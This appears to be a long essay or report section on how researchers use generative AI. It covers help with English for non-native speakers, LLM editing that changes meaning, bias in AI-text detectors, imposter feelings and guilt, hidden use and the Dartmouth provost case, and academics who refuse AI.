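These results fit the idea that people with the least help with their English gained the most from AI. They don't show that language was the main reason for using it. AI writing in English-speaking countries grew about three quarters as much as elsewhere, and most authors there had less of a language barrier to overcome. First authors who had recently been publishing at a high rate also increased their use more, especially in non-English-speaking countries, which looks more like the pressure to publish. (Whether the tools raised anyone's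 output is a separate question, though Liu and colleagues did find a modest association.)

The team classified authors by the country of their institution, so a Chinese postdoc in Boston counted as working in an English-speaking country. This probably made the gap look smaller than it is. A more serious problem for the equity case is that the method is much less sensitive to light proofreading than to rewriting. The case is most persuasive when researchers use AI to correct sentences they have already written, and the study mainly detected heavier use. A researcher who struggles with English may well need a thorough rewrite, but someone who let a model write the discussion section could produce the same signal.

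*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) found that demand for ChatGPT was strong enough for researchers to use it despite a prohibition. OpenAI did not allow access from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries, and China added its own restrictions. The team had ChatGPT polish thousands of scientific abstracts, trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals, and ran it on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023, the software identified ChatGPT use in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access.

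In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, use did not differ significantly between countries with and without access. The gap opened later, but before China's first major LLM reached the general public there. People in restricted countries could buy approved accounts and foreign phone numbers online, or connect through an intermediary. To compare countries where demand should have been similar, Bao and colleagues also looked only at Asian countries where English is not an official language. They again found somewhat more use where OpenAI forbade it.

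More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries were Chinese, so the finding is largely about China. Chinese scientists might have had other reasons to want ChatGPT, including strong pressure to publish. But the software was trained on polished abstracts, so it was set up to detect roughly the kind of help at issue in the equity case. Many scientists evidently thought that help was worth some trouble.

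### What AI editing does to the text

A good human editor corrects the English without changing the claim. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested whether LLMs do the same. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, each with an expert's comments and the student's own revision. They gave the essays and comments to three commercial models with various instructions, including one to correct the grammar without changing the content. They compared the results using software that turns each text into a point in space, with texts of similar meaning close together.

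The students' own revisions moved the points representing their essays slightly and in many directions, while the models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no human essay had been. This happened even when the models were told to correct only grammar. One student had concluded that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks "do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model asked for a grammar edit wrote nearly the opposite, that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and added that careful implementation would let America reap the advantages.

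No researcher would want that done to a results section, but the test differed from an ordinary request for proofreading. The prompt for a grammar edit also included the expert's comments, some of them about claims and evidence, which may have encouraged the models to change more than grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues thought the comments restrained the models instead, and the emotional tone of the essays did shift even more without them. A better reason to be cautious about the result is that the models tested were small and cheap, and stronger ones have since surpassed them, although many researchers use free versions that may be no better.

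Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, reached a more reassuring conclusion about meaning. They had three older models polish texts that included 1,000 abstracts of scientific papers, then compared each polished text with its original. On a scale where 1 means the same, 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. The two disagree less than they seem to. Both studies compared whole texts, so high scores rule out a complete change of subject but not a reversed conclusion, because one missing "not" hardly changes the overall similarity of two abstracts about the same experiment.

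Neither study tested how well non-native speakers notice such changes in their own papers. They know their results well, so they should catch a reversed finding. A subtler change, such as "may contribute to" becoming "drives", is harder to catch if they are unsure how strong each phrase sounds. Researchers who need the most help with their English are probably also the least able to spot these changes.

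Polishing also makes writing more alike. Sourati and colleagues found that LLM polishing reduced the variation in writing complexity between texts by 21–50%. They also found that the variation among real computer science abstracts had already been falling for years, but fell faster after ChatGPT's release.

Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024. In 2024, scientists' vocabulary became denser and their sentence structure simpler, and the shift was strongest among Chinese, Japanese and Korean authors. The same changes appeared when the team had LLMs polish 1,000 abstracts that Chinese researchers had written in 2020. Many of the changes were small. For example, words in the Chinese papers grew by an average of a tenth of a letter relative to papers by British and American authors. Polishing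 also left the existing differences between Chinese and English authors largely in place.

An individual author may use AI precisely to sound like everyone else, because a reviewer who finds nothing odd about the English has to discuss the experiment. Readers get fewer distinctive voices and, as Lin and colleagues warn, prose that people outside the field may find harder to follow. It is difficult to see why a Nepali ecologist should carry the burden of keeping scientific English varied when her British colleague never had to.

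A stronger objection is that AI protects an unfair standard by helping individuals meet it. An editor who receives fluent English from every country has less reason to tolerate an awkward sentence, or to publish summaries in other languages, as Amano and colleagues wanted. Someone who can't or won't use AI would then stand out more. This could well happen, but a trainee with a paper to submit this month can't wait for journals to change their standards. Journals could also accept imperfect English while allowing AI editing.

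Fluent prose may lose value as readers associate it with machines. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026) describes AI-generated writing as "syntactically flat, lexically precious, oily, and boring". If reviewers share that dislike, they may penalize non-native speakers who use AI for sounding like a chatbot instead of for broken English.

### Detectors and false accusations

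In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested several programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text, using essays from an English exam for foreign students. These detectors tended to mistake non-native speakers' writing for a machine's. Many detectors of the time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often rely on common words and safe constructions. A student who had used no AI could therefore be accused of using it because their English was limited, and asking a chatbot to add fancier vocabulary might have made the essay look more human.

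That result is now out of date as a description of particular products. When Bao and colleagues tested two popular detectors on scientific abstracts a year later, the programs seldom flagged human writing but missed much of what ChatGPT had polished. The errors of their own software were not significantly greater on papers from the restricted countries, none of which is mainly English-speaking. In their 2026 study, Abdulhai and colleagues used a newer detector, Pangram, to identify AI-written peer reviews. They described its false-alarm rate as low but did not compare its errors for native and non-native reviewers.

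Lin and colleagues tried to use detectors to find out whether non-native speakers used LLMs more, but found the detectors too unreliable on scientific texts. The bias reported in 2023 may have shrunk or disappeared in the best current products, but a low average error rate does not show that it has. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of all papers could still wrongly flag 3% of those by one group, and a university would need to know the rate for that group before acting on a result.

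Better detectors would not remove the risk to non-native speakers, because many non-native speakers do use AI. Suppose a journal allows language editing but forbids AI drafting. An author who wrote a paper herself and had a model smooth every paragraph may get a high score even from a perfectly accurate detector, because the score doesn't distinguish editing from drafting. Native speakers who need less editing will face this problem less often. Earlier drafts would be better evidence that she followed the rule, if she has kept them.

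### Whether supervisors could do the editing instead

In *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees* (2025), Elizabeth Wolkovich, an ecologist at the University of British Columbia who blogs as Lizzie, rejected the equity argument for trainees using AI. She agreed that the dominance of English is unfair but did not think AI was a good remedy. She considered her corrections part of a student's training, which students miss if a chatbot corrects their text first. Nobody in her laboratory at the time was a native English speaker. She was happy to edit their writing and doubted that it took longer than editing native speakers' writing, since fixing grammar is quick compared with teaching someone to write well.

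Having a supervisor edit a student's English has many advantages. She knows the science, so she is less likely than a chatbot to reverse a conclusion while tidying a sentence, and she can ask what the student meant. She can also explain a correction and notice when the same mistake comes back in the next chapter. Wolkovich would rather read a few grammatical errors than AI-edited prose, so her students avoid the penalty for imperfect English that makes the tools attractive. Journals don't share that tolerance, but she edits the paper before the student submits it.

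Wolkovich's solution depends on trainees having a supervisor who is willing to edit their writing, as she is, and some do. Grunwald said that advisers at MIT often have to edit non-native speakers' theses significantly, though he mentioned it as a frustration that had led the faculty to ask for an English test. Wolkovich's colleagues seemed less willing. Most of those she talked to were content for students to have AI edit their text, and one was "so relieved" to have less editing to do. One reader who commented on her post was surprised that advisers edit students' writing at all when they are not co-authors.

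Elsewhere the help may not exist. A supervisor in Nepal or Bangladesh is probably a non-native speaker too, and may find it just as hard to publish. Amano and colleagues found that researchers there, all of whom had already published in English, had no help with the English in most of their papers, either as a favour or from a paid editor. The survey did not ask who had done the favours, so it can't show how many supervisors edit. But if supervisors in those countries routinely corrected their students' English, more papers should have been checked. Postdocs and junior professors have the same difficulty because nobody is responsible for teaching them to write any more. AI writing has grown faster at lower-ranked universities and in countries with weaker English, as one would expect if people turn to a chatbot when they can't turn to a colleague.

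Some students turn down human help with their writing. Grunwald (2026) reported in *The Temptations and Risks Posed to Multilingual Communicators Posed By Generative AI* that MIT recommended a foundational writing class to more than 40 new graduate students in August 2025, but only five took it. He suspected that students now let AI fix their texts, and argued that this harms non-native speakers most, because they never learn the basics that would free them from the tool. He called the evidence circumstantial, and the timing does not fit his explanation well, since the classes were almost full in autumn 2024, when ChatGPT was nearly two years old. Enrolment had also been poor in the 2023–24 academic year, when only 17 of the 72 students whom MIT advised to take a class at that level did so. Many said that they had more urgent work or a timetable clash.

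A trainee with a willing supervisor and several years left to learn has good reason to accept Wolkovich's offer, at least for a first draft. But if an ecologist in Kathmandu with a finished study and nobody to check her English gave up AI editing, she would again face the delays and rejections that Amano and colleagues recorded in 2021. Even Wolkovich lets AI correct grammar when she is on the committee of someone else's student, provided the student documents the changes.

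## Imposter feelings, guilt and hidden use

A researcher who worries about her English can have a chatbot correct a draft before any colleague sees it. The same privacy attracts people with imposter feelings, who can ask a chatbot basic questions without exposing their doubts. It is less clear whether this makes them more confident in the long run, or what harm it does them if colleagues find out.

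### Measuring imposter feelings

The psychologists Pauline Clance and Suzanne Imes described the "imposter phenomenon" in 1978, after working with more than 150 high-achieving women. Many of them believed they had fooled everyone, despite their degrees and professional honours. They attributed their successes to luck or to other people's misjudgement, so a new success did little to reassure them. Later researchers found the same pattern in men.

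Research training provides many occasions for such doubts. Trainees get drafts back covered in comments, face sceptical questions at conferences and lose fellowship competitions. These experiences are normal, but *Impostor Syndrome in Graduate School*, a book chapter that builds on Clance's work, warns that perfectionists may fixate on them.

The best-known measure of imposter feelings is a questionnaire that Clance published in 1985. Respondents rate 20 statements from 1 ("not at all true") to 5 ("very true"), for a total between 20 and 100. By convention, 41 to 60 counts as moderate, 61 to 80 as frequent and anything higher as intense. In *Exploring Imposter Syndrome in Graduate Allied Health Students*, a pilot study of 103 trainee therapists, the median score was 68.

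Some alarming figures on imposter feelings depend on the cutoff researchers use. Binghamton University publicised a finding by its psychologist Jiyun Elizabeth Shin that 97.5% of women in science and engineering graduate programmes had at least moderate imposter feelings. Shin surveyed 80 women, according to Women's Agenda's *Most female STEM students experience imposter syndrome*, so the figure means 78 of them. On Clance's scale, someone who answers "rarely" to 19 statements and "sometimes" to one scores 41, which counts as moderate. Among medical undergraduates, estimates range from about 31% to 76%, depending on the sample and the measure. Imposter feelings are clearly common among graduate students, but these samples are too small and varied to estimate what share of all doctoral students have them.

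Todd and McIlroy developed an impostor syndrome scale specifically for students because the original concept was general. *Construction and validation of an academic impostor syndrome measure* describes the scale, which has ten statements, including "I believe that when I do well, it is by accident."

### From doubt to AI use and back

One view is that AI relieves these feelings. Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, points out that students can use an AI tool without facing impatience, being judged in front of their peers or having to admit to an instructor that they are lost. A trainee who has privately caught up on the basics may join a discussion she would otherwise have avoided.

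The opposite view is that AI deepens doubt, because a good result no longer proves the author's ability. A column in the Oman Observer, *The new form of Imposter Syndrome* (2026), describes people wondering whether they deserve an achievement that a machine helped to produce. People with imposter feelings already explain their successes away, and AI is a more convincing explanation than luck because it is partly true.

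Suppose a doctoral student doesn't know how to analyse her data. She is afraid of looking stupid in front of a postdoc in her lab, so she gives the data to a chatbot. The analysis works and her supervisor praises it, but she credits the chatbot, so the praise doesn't make her more confident. She also misses the chance to hear that the postdoc once struggled with the same test. She goes back to the chatbot for the next analysis because she still doubts herself and now has something to hide. If she has learned less than she would have by working it out herself, some of her doubt is justified. She could break the cycle by checking the analysis until she understood it, or by telling the postdoc how she had done it.

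Ayyildiz studied the first half of this loop, from doubt to use, by surveying 650 undergraduates in the health professions. The correlation between imposter feelings and AI use was 0.30, which means that imposter feelings account for about 9% of the variation in AI use. Loneliness in learning, such as feeling unable to ask for help in class or on a ward, correlated more strongly with AI use, at 0.39. After Ayyildiz adjusted for loneliness and a sense of helplessness, the link between imposter feelings and AI use fell to 0.11. We would expect this drop if students who doubt themselves turn to AI partly because they feel cut off from people. However, the students answered every question in one sitting, and the result fits just as well if heavy AI use makes students lonelier.

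Wang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Use Styles Shape Academic Engagement*, studied whether using AI leads to self-doubt. In October 2025 they asked 478 Chinese undergraduates how they used AI for important academic work, and a month later they measured the students' imposter feelings.

| What students reported in October | Correlation with imposter feelings in November |
|---|---|
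| Using AI often | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Reading its output critically | −0.24 |
| Adopting its output without major changes | 0.30 |
| Finding their university's AI policy clear | 0.45 |

Wang and colleagues found that these students' imposter feelings were linked to how they used AI, but almost not at all to how often they used it. Students who questioned the output felt less like imposters and students who copied it felt more like them, which supports both views to some extent. The links with critical and uncritical use barely changed after the team adjusted for class ranking and frequency of use.

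Wang and colleagues measured use in October and imposter feelings a month later. Because they did not also measure imposter feelings in October, the students who copied most may have been those who already trusted themselves least. The team acknowledged that the design could not establish cause. Its correlation for uncritical use is the same size as the one Ayyildiz found for overall use, but Wang and colleagues suggest that use leads to imposter feelings, while Ayyildiz suggests the reverse. The two explanations may both be right, as the loop would suggest, but neither study can show that.

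The strongest and oddest correlation in the table is that students who found their university's AI policy clear had more imposter feelings. Both ways of using AI were strongly linked to those feelings when students found the policy clear, but neither was significantly linked when they found it unclear. Wang and colleagues suggested that clear rules make students more conscious of whether their work counts as their own. Another possible explanation is that anxious students study the rules more closely.

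*استخدام طلبة الدراسات العليا لتطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي في البحث العلمي*, by المحمدي, حمد and colleagues, is the study closest to research trainees and surveyed 575 graduate students at Saudi universities. It reported a rate of imposter feelings of 68% among those who used AI in their research and 57% among those who did not, but no statistically significant relationship. If these are shares of students, an 11-point gap in a sample this size would normally be significant, so the percentages may be average scores, or the test may have compared something else. The result is weak evidence for either view.

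In *Who did it?*, Batista-Toledo and Gavilan (2026) report three experiments with social science students, comparing tasks that encouraged them to hand the work to AI with tasks in which AI only supported them. Encouraging delegation weakened students' sense that the work was their own. Imposter feelings depended on how students used AI, and intensified over time. Batista-Toledo and Gavilan connect this with the "sleeper effect", psychologists' name for an influence that grows after a delay.

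These experiments are the best support for the claim that using AI leads in turn to more self-doubt, at least when AI does the task itself. They give less reason to worry about a trainee who asks a chatbot to explain something. A doctoral student also has years to return to an analysis and understand it, which a participant in an experiment has little reason to do.

### Guilt about using AI

When people use AI, imposter feelings (doubts about their own ability) can be hard to separate from guilt (the sense that they have done something wrong). *Understanding AI guilt* (2025), which presents a questionnaire for students, defines AI guilt as moral discomfort about using generative AI, including fear of what others will think and a feeling of being disingenuous.

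Academics also feel guilty about using AI. Nair (2026), in *The "AI Guilt Complex"*, summarised a study of university faculty in which 26% felt they were cheating when they used AI, although they had broken no formal guideline, and 35% worried that using it might undermine their credibility as researchers. The study appears to be Vassallo's *The AI guilt complex* (2026), from the University of Malta. Nair wrote for Enago, which sells AI services to authors and so has an interest in telling them not to feel guilty.

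Non-users of AI often reported more guilt than users. This could be a selection effect, since people who would feel guiltiest about using AI have the most reason to avoid it. Guilt may also fade with practice. In *Feeling Guilty Being a c(ai)borg* (Aal, Aal and colleagues, 2025), seven researchers recorded their own use of AI for a year and described moving from guilt and reluctance to confidence as they became more skilled and more open about it. Their account is personal testimony, and researchers who stopped using AI out of guilt would not have had this experience to report.

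Many students use LLMs despite feeling guilty. *Current status of medical students' use of large language models* reports that 27% of 190 medical students surveyed in 2024 had used an LLM for their graduation thesis, and 88% of 151 surveyed in 2025. Among the users, 69% thought this would not compromise academic integrity, but 48% worried about misconduct. At least 17% therefore held both views, perhaps because they thought their own use was honest but were unsure that an examiner would agree.

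That uncertainty comes partly from what universities tell students. Australian researchers surveyed 8,021 students at four universities and held focus groups with 79 participants. According to Wonkhe's *Shame and fear won't fix students' AI use*, they concluded that students come to associate AI with guilt and anxiety through official messages, the way policies are framed and the stories they tell each other. This fits the odd result from China, where imposter feelings were higher among students who found the rules clear.

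### How colleagues judge people who use AI

People who hide their AI use tend to assume that others would think less of them for it. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, Duke University doctoral candidate Jessica Reif began studying this after employees who had no complaint about AI's output told her they were reluctant to use it at work because of how colleagues might react.

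*Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) reports three experiments. In the first, participants expected others to find them lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got it from another source. In the second, participants did judge employees who used AI as lazier, less competent and less diligent than employees who had other help or none. In the third, a hiring task with a financial incentive to choose well, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

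The published paper covers four experiments with 4,439 participants in total, according to Price's *Journal Article: Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025). In one experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when AI suited the task, and people who often used AI themselves judged other users less harshly. The penalty for admitting to AI use therefore depends on who hears the admission. A trainee usually can't choose the members of a hiring committee or find out beforehand how they feel about AI.

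The penalty also appears when people can see the finished work. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers who believed that an engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. A trainee who shows a supervisor a working program is in a similar situation. Because the code was identical, the lower rating reflected a belief about the engineer rather than a fault in the work. That belief isn't necessarily irrational, since code written with AI is weaker evidence of what its author could do alone.

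AI users may get less help as well as less respect. In *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, co-workers tended to see people who worked with AI as dependent on it, and helped them less. If the same happens in laboratories, a student who turns to a chatbot because she feels isolated could become more isolated.

Trainees also cannot count on the penalty disappearing as a younger generation takes over. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* asked 1,030 people to rate advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and the effect was stronger among younger participants.

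None of these experiments involved academics judging other academics. A hiring committee has publications and reference letters to consider, which could make a candidate's AI use matter less. But the committee is trying to assess the candidate's own ability, and AI use makes that harder. There is good evidence of a penalty for AI use in many settings, but its size in academic hiring is unknown.

### How a penalty leads to hidden use

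Many researchers do not disclose AI use in their papers. In the survey that Trivedi and colleagues described, 39% of respondents said they always disclosed it when submitting or publishing, and a third said they never had, though some of that third may have had none to disclose. Fewer than 2% of the articles that Xu examined carried a declaration, which suggests that disclosure is much rarer than researchers say. The two sets of researchers differ, and some journals may collect a statement without printing it, but respondents may also have overstated how often they disclose AI use.

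Disclosure varied with career stage and field. Among senior academics, 47% always disclosed their use of AI. In medicine 70% always did and 9% never did, while in science and engineering 34% always did. In a February 2026 essay, Venkitachalam, a surgeon and editor who works for Enago, suggested that early-career researchers may fear for their careers if they admit to using AI, while senior scholars may use it quietly and express scepticism in public. The survey supports the first suggestion better than the second. A professor with a permanent post has less to lose by being open, though medicine's high figure suggests that a field's customs matter at least as much as job security.

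An example with invented numbers shows why a trainee might stay silent about using AI. Ana has used AI in her papers and has a 50% chance of a post she values at 100, so her expected value is 50. If she admits the AI use, her chance falls to 45% and the expected value to 45. If she hides it, there is a 4% chance that somebody finds out and she loses any chance of the post. The expected value is then 48, so she hides it. She would do better to disclose only if the chance of discovery were above 10%.

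If every other candidate has also used AI and admits it, Ana's admission doesn't put her at a disadvantage, because the committee cannot prefer anyone else on that ground. Each person who hides their use makes it riskier for the others to admit theirs. A trainee who would happily disclose in an open field may therefore stay silent in a secretive one, without being any less honest by nature.

Hidden use also misleads people who are new to a laboratory. If eight of its ten members use AI but only three say so, a new student sees seven people who seem to manage without it. If she uses AI, she may conclude that she needs help that most of her colleagues don't. If she refuses it, she may attribute their faster progress to talent. Either mistake can add to imposter feelings, and an honest conversation about how people work would correct both. She also can't learn from the five who hide their use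 which uses of AI went well or badly.

Even people who write about AI in universities can misjudge how many academics use it. In *Nearly Everyone in Academia is Using AI*, Barbaro Simovski (2026) cited a Chronicle of Higher Education survey as showing that most faculty use AI for writing. The Chronicle reported that most had not used it to write, but thought limited use was acceptable. She argued more persuasively that when academics treat AI use as a moral failing, those who use it have an incentive to hide it to protect their status.

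### The Dartmouth provost

The most prominent case of undisclosed use led to the resignation in October 2026 of Santiago Schnell, a mathematical biologist and the provost of Dartmouth College, its most senior academic officer after the president. That August, he had published a column in *The Washington Post* about AI cheating, urging universities to offer degrees that distinguish what students can do alone from what they can do with AI. The news outlet Semafor checked the column with the AI detector Pangram, which labelled it 100% AI-generated. Schnell replied that the column was based on his own thinking and that he had used ChatGPT to refine a few arguments and check the grammar (Palmer, 2026, *Dartmouth Provost's "AI Dependency" Sparks Backlash*).

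The student newspaper then tested Schnell's other writing and found high rates of AI use in his recent work but none in what he had written before ChatGPT's release, according to ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026). A detector that misclassified his natural style as AI-generated would probably have flagged the older writing too. The tests could not show, however, whether AI had drafted the recent texts or heavily edited them. Schnell told the newspaper that AI did not replace his research, judgement or authorship. Students and faculty complained of a double standard.

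Dartmouth's president appointed a committee of five to examine the provost's use of AI. The committee's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) draws on Schnell's conversations with Claude, an LLM that the university provides, rather than on AI detectors. Schnell had asked Claude to write a referee's report on a chemistry paper he wrote alone, correct the manuscript files and revise a figure. He disclosed none of this to the journal, although the committee found that the journal's publisher had required disclosure since at least 2023. Schnell told the president that he had relied on older instructions to authors, and that disclosing would have been the best approach. In October he told the journal that he had used ChatGPT for language, code and consistency checks, but did not mention Claude.

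The committee also found that the newspaper column clearly broke the *Post*'s disclosure policy, and that Schnell "was not forthcoming about his AI use". He had handed over his university laptop but not the records of his personal AI accounts, and had not met the committee at the time it requested. He resigned on October 28. The president wrote in Dartmouth's *An Update on the Provost Review* (2026) that resigning was Schnell's decision.

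Among the findings against Schnell, the failures to disclose are more serious than the editing itself, because the chemistry journal would have accepted this kind of AI use with a short statement. Barbaro Simovski objected that he had lost his job over a tool that almost everyone uses. In an Inside Higher Ed survey, 65% of provosts said they drafted messages to staff or students with AI. But drafting a memo with AI breaks no publisher's rule, and Simovski herself attributed Schnell's resignation to evasiveness and a lack of cooperation.

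The obvious lesson for trainees is to disclose their AI use, since the penalty for admitting it is small compared with the loss of a career. But trainees who want to hide it could instead conclude that the provost's mistake was to use his employer's account. *Dartmouth Provost Resigns Over AI Use* (Palmer, 2026) noted that the committee relied on the chat logs that were available, which came from the university's own system. Most researchers in Springer Nature's survey used free AI tools or paid for them personally, so their universities would have no such logs.

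## The case for refusing despite the pressure

Researchers who never use generative AI often have to explain why. *Meet the academics refusing to use generative AI*, a feature published in *Nature* in May 2026, described them as having their reasons and being "sick of arguing about it". The journal had interviewed Tanisha Jowsey, who led a statement against AI in her field. That statement, *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), set out the position of 419 researchers from 32 countries who interpret interviews and similar material.

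Many researchers who refuse AI still accept some uses of it. Jowsey and colleagues object to its use in one family of methods. The cosmologist Trotta (2026), in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, asked for restraint rather than abstinence. Refusers also have different reasons, and a person can accept one reason and reject the rest.

### Writing as part of thinking

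Joe Moran, a professor of English, said in Times Higher Education's *Are academics making an (em) dash for AI?* (2026) that he already knows how to write and that AI would not help him with the "untidily human business" of reading, thinking and weighing evidence. For example, a historian who writes a paragraph on why a treaty failed has to decide which cause mattered most and what supports that choice, but a model can supply a fluent paragraph before the historian has decided either.

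Some programmers feel the same about code. In *Why I don't use generative AI*, an academic describes retyping other people's code by hand to work out why they wrote it that way. The academic argues that an LLM has no intentions, so there is nobody's reasoning to reconstruct from its code.

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) covered 868 scientists who program, mostly at American universities, in summer 2025. Of the 210 who explained why they did not regularly use AI for programming, 45 wanted to become or remain self-reliant, 41 found that the tools saved them no time and 40 found them inaccurate. The complaints about speed and accuracy have lost much of their force since then, but the wish for self-reliance remains as strong a reason to refuse, because a coding agent that works well leaves its user even less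 to do.

Trotta's essay begins with a colleague who could now do in a day what used to take three months. Trotta feared that research students would become "little more than prompt engineers", and that universities would replace expensive doctoral fellowships with cheap access to AI agents. He based his case partly on experiments on thinking and learning, and partly on his belief that LLMs could not yet handle entirely novel problems. Results in mathematics have since disproved that belief, but his main argument does not depend on it. He holds that academia exists to advance knowledge for humans, so a correct result that nobody understands only partly serves that purpose.

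In *Why do we do astrophysics?*, the astrophysicist Hogg (2026) reaches a similar view from Kant's principle that people are always ends and never merely means. He dislikes hearing that an LLM does some task "better than a graduate student". He thinks a student should be given the task because she will learn from it, so giving it to a faster machine removes the reason for doing it. Hogg still uses LLMs himself to learn unfamiliar programming languages.

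### Labour, energy and corporate power

Other objections concern how companies make the tools. Moran complained that companies had trained LLMs on everything he had written in 30 years without asking him. Jowsey and her co-signatories raised concerns about the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for AI companies. In a passage that Glessmer (2026) quotes, they conceded that these concerns were ethical rather than methodological, but considered the two "interconnected".

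In O'Brien's survey, 45 of the 210 non-users cited ethical concerns, as many as cited self-reliance, and 25 of those 45 mentioned the environment. Rincon finds it inconsistent that academics who complained three years ago that politicians ignored climate science are now rushing to adopt a technology that worsens climate change. Hogg also called the environmental numbers "staggering", but added that astrophysics as already practised is very damaging too. The environmental argument is stronger against a coding agent that runs all night than against a grammar check, which uses far less energy.

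Teachers have turned similar objections into eight commitments in *An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (2025), which had 1,061 verified signatures by the end of November 2025. The signatories promise not to use AI to mark work, give feedback or design courses, not to promote products built on "unethically-developed foundation models", and to respect students who refuse. The commitments apply to teaching, but anyone who thinks the products unethical has the same reason not to use them for research.

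Those who object to corporate power argue that even free use helps AI companies. *Why I don't use generative AI* argues that companies track usage and treat it as proof of demand, which helps them sell the product to others. Mathematicians founded the Association for Human Mathematics in September 2026. The association accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products, whatever the consequences for the subject. Its members promise not to work for commercial AI companies or publish AI-generated texts.

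The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that evaluates AI systems, has an extra reason for caution. Its *AIAL Statement on Generative AI and Scientific Integrity* (2026) points out that companies keep changing their models and eventually withdraw them, which makes it hard to rely on findings that depended on one. In October the lab made non-use the default, so anyone who wants to use AI must justify it. Members should write down their reasons, look for alternatives, including a person who could help, and consider how much of the work they would hand over. They may generate code if they have designed the program themselves. The lab strongly questions using AI to produce hypotheses and rules out heavy use.

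A university could in principle train a model on text whose authors had agreed to that use, and run it without relying on a company, which would address many of the objections in this group. But the academic who retypes code considered such models and still had no interest in reading programs with no intent behind them.

### The pressure each user adds

The same academic noticed that hearing colleagues talk about using LLMs, whatever their opinions of AI, made the tools seem potentially useful. "I do not want to contribute to this mass effect", the academic wrote. Disclosing AI use does not solve this problem. Hiding it would deceive readers, but admitting it would signal endorsement, and a reader who follows the example may be less careful. Someone who accepts this argument can avoid both deception and endorsement only by not using AI.

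Users can also put pressure on others by producing many papers. Hogg imagined astronomers letting LLMs do whole projects. He estimated that an LLM might eventually finish a project about 10⁵ times as fast as a capable team, in minutes rather than months, and that astronomers in the United States had enough computing power to run around 10⁴ copies at once. Together, the copies would work at 10⁹ times the rate of one human. Even if he is wrong by a factor of a million, they would produce as many papers as a thousand astronomers, and people in the field are supposed to read and cite whatever is relevant to their work. Hogg admitted that good ideas might run out first, but thought that LLMs would dominate the field even then.

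Some evidence suggests that AI use spreads between colleagues. In *Earlier citation practices are linked to signs of artificial intelligence use*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) followed 71,133 authors from 2023 to September 2026. They predicted what share of each author's abstracts would look AI-assisted, based on factors such as field, country and output, and called authors whose actual share was lower "resistant". Among authors who were resistant in 2023–2024, those with at least one non-resistant collaborator had a higher share of AI-like abstracts in 2025, relative to the prediction, than those whose collaborators were all resistant. The difference was about 6 percentage points.

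We would expect this if colleagues influence each other. But a collaborator may have rewritten a joint abstract, or like-minded people may choose to work together. Chen and colleagues measured wording, so the researchers they count as resistant include people who use AI heavily for code and people who have no objection to it.

### What refusal costs

Refusers describe feeling out of place. The academic who retypes code was "increasingly becoming the odd one out" at work and felt obliged to explain their refusal. Rincon's colleagues told him they couldn't understand refusing AI, which they compared to refusing to use a computer. Moran can't fully refuse, because his university's website and email software keep offering him an AI assistant. He most resents that AI has made him suspicious of his students when he marks their work.

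People who refuse can also lose work. Members of the Association for Human Mathematics agree to tell their collaborators about their commitments, according to its *Members* page, and some collaborators may prefer a partner without them. Membership is public, so a hiring committee can look it up. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, warns that hiring and funding may come to reward AI use for its own sake. That would leave out researchers "unwilling to use technologies controlled by organisations whose values they do not share", according to a passage quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *Mathematicians raise the alarm of AI threats to profession as tech encroaches* (2026).

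Researchers who refuse to use AI can't always expect support from their universities either. In *On the Uncritical Adoption of “AI” in Academia*, an academic at Maynooth University who blogs as telescoper (2026) endorsed all the demands of a Dutch open letter that calls for a ban on AI in student assignments and for academics' freedom to keep it out of their research. He doubted that his university's management agreed with them all.

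These accounts all come from people who still work in universities, so they may understate the harm to anyone who left. But refusal may win respect from some committees, since the non-users in Reif's hiring experiment were less willing to choose AI users. Researchers who refuse also have company. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l’IA d’OpenAI* (2026) reported that by October 21 the association had 1,008 members, of whom 654 had taken an optional pledge not to use AI in their research.

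### Whether only the secure can afford to refuse

Moran is a professor who writes for a living in his first language. A postdoc who has a year left on her contract and needs hours to turn her results into acceptable English would give up much more than he would by refusing AI. O'Brien and colleagues found that students and less experienced programmers used AI most, and Chen and colleagues found that authors at institutions in non-English-speaking countries were less likely to keep resisting it. Hogg opposed a ban partly because it would especially restrict early-career researchers.

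Many refusers accept that refusing is harder for some people than for others, and conclude that those who can do it most easily should go first. Rincon addressed his plea to tenured colleagues for this reason. The mathematicians' association admits graduate students as well as professors, and its working groups on hiring and journal policies could make refusal easier for people without permanent jobs. The AI Accountability Lab recommends turning to local experts first for help with a task, much as Wolkovich edits her students' English herself.

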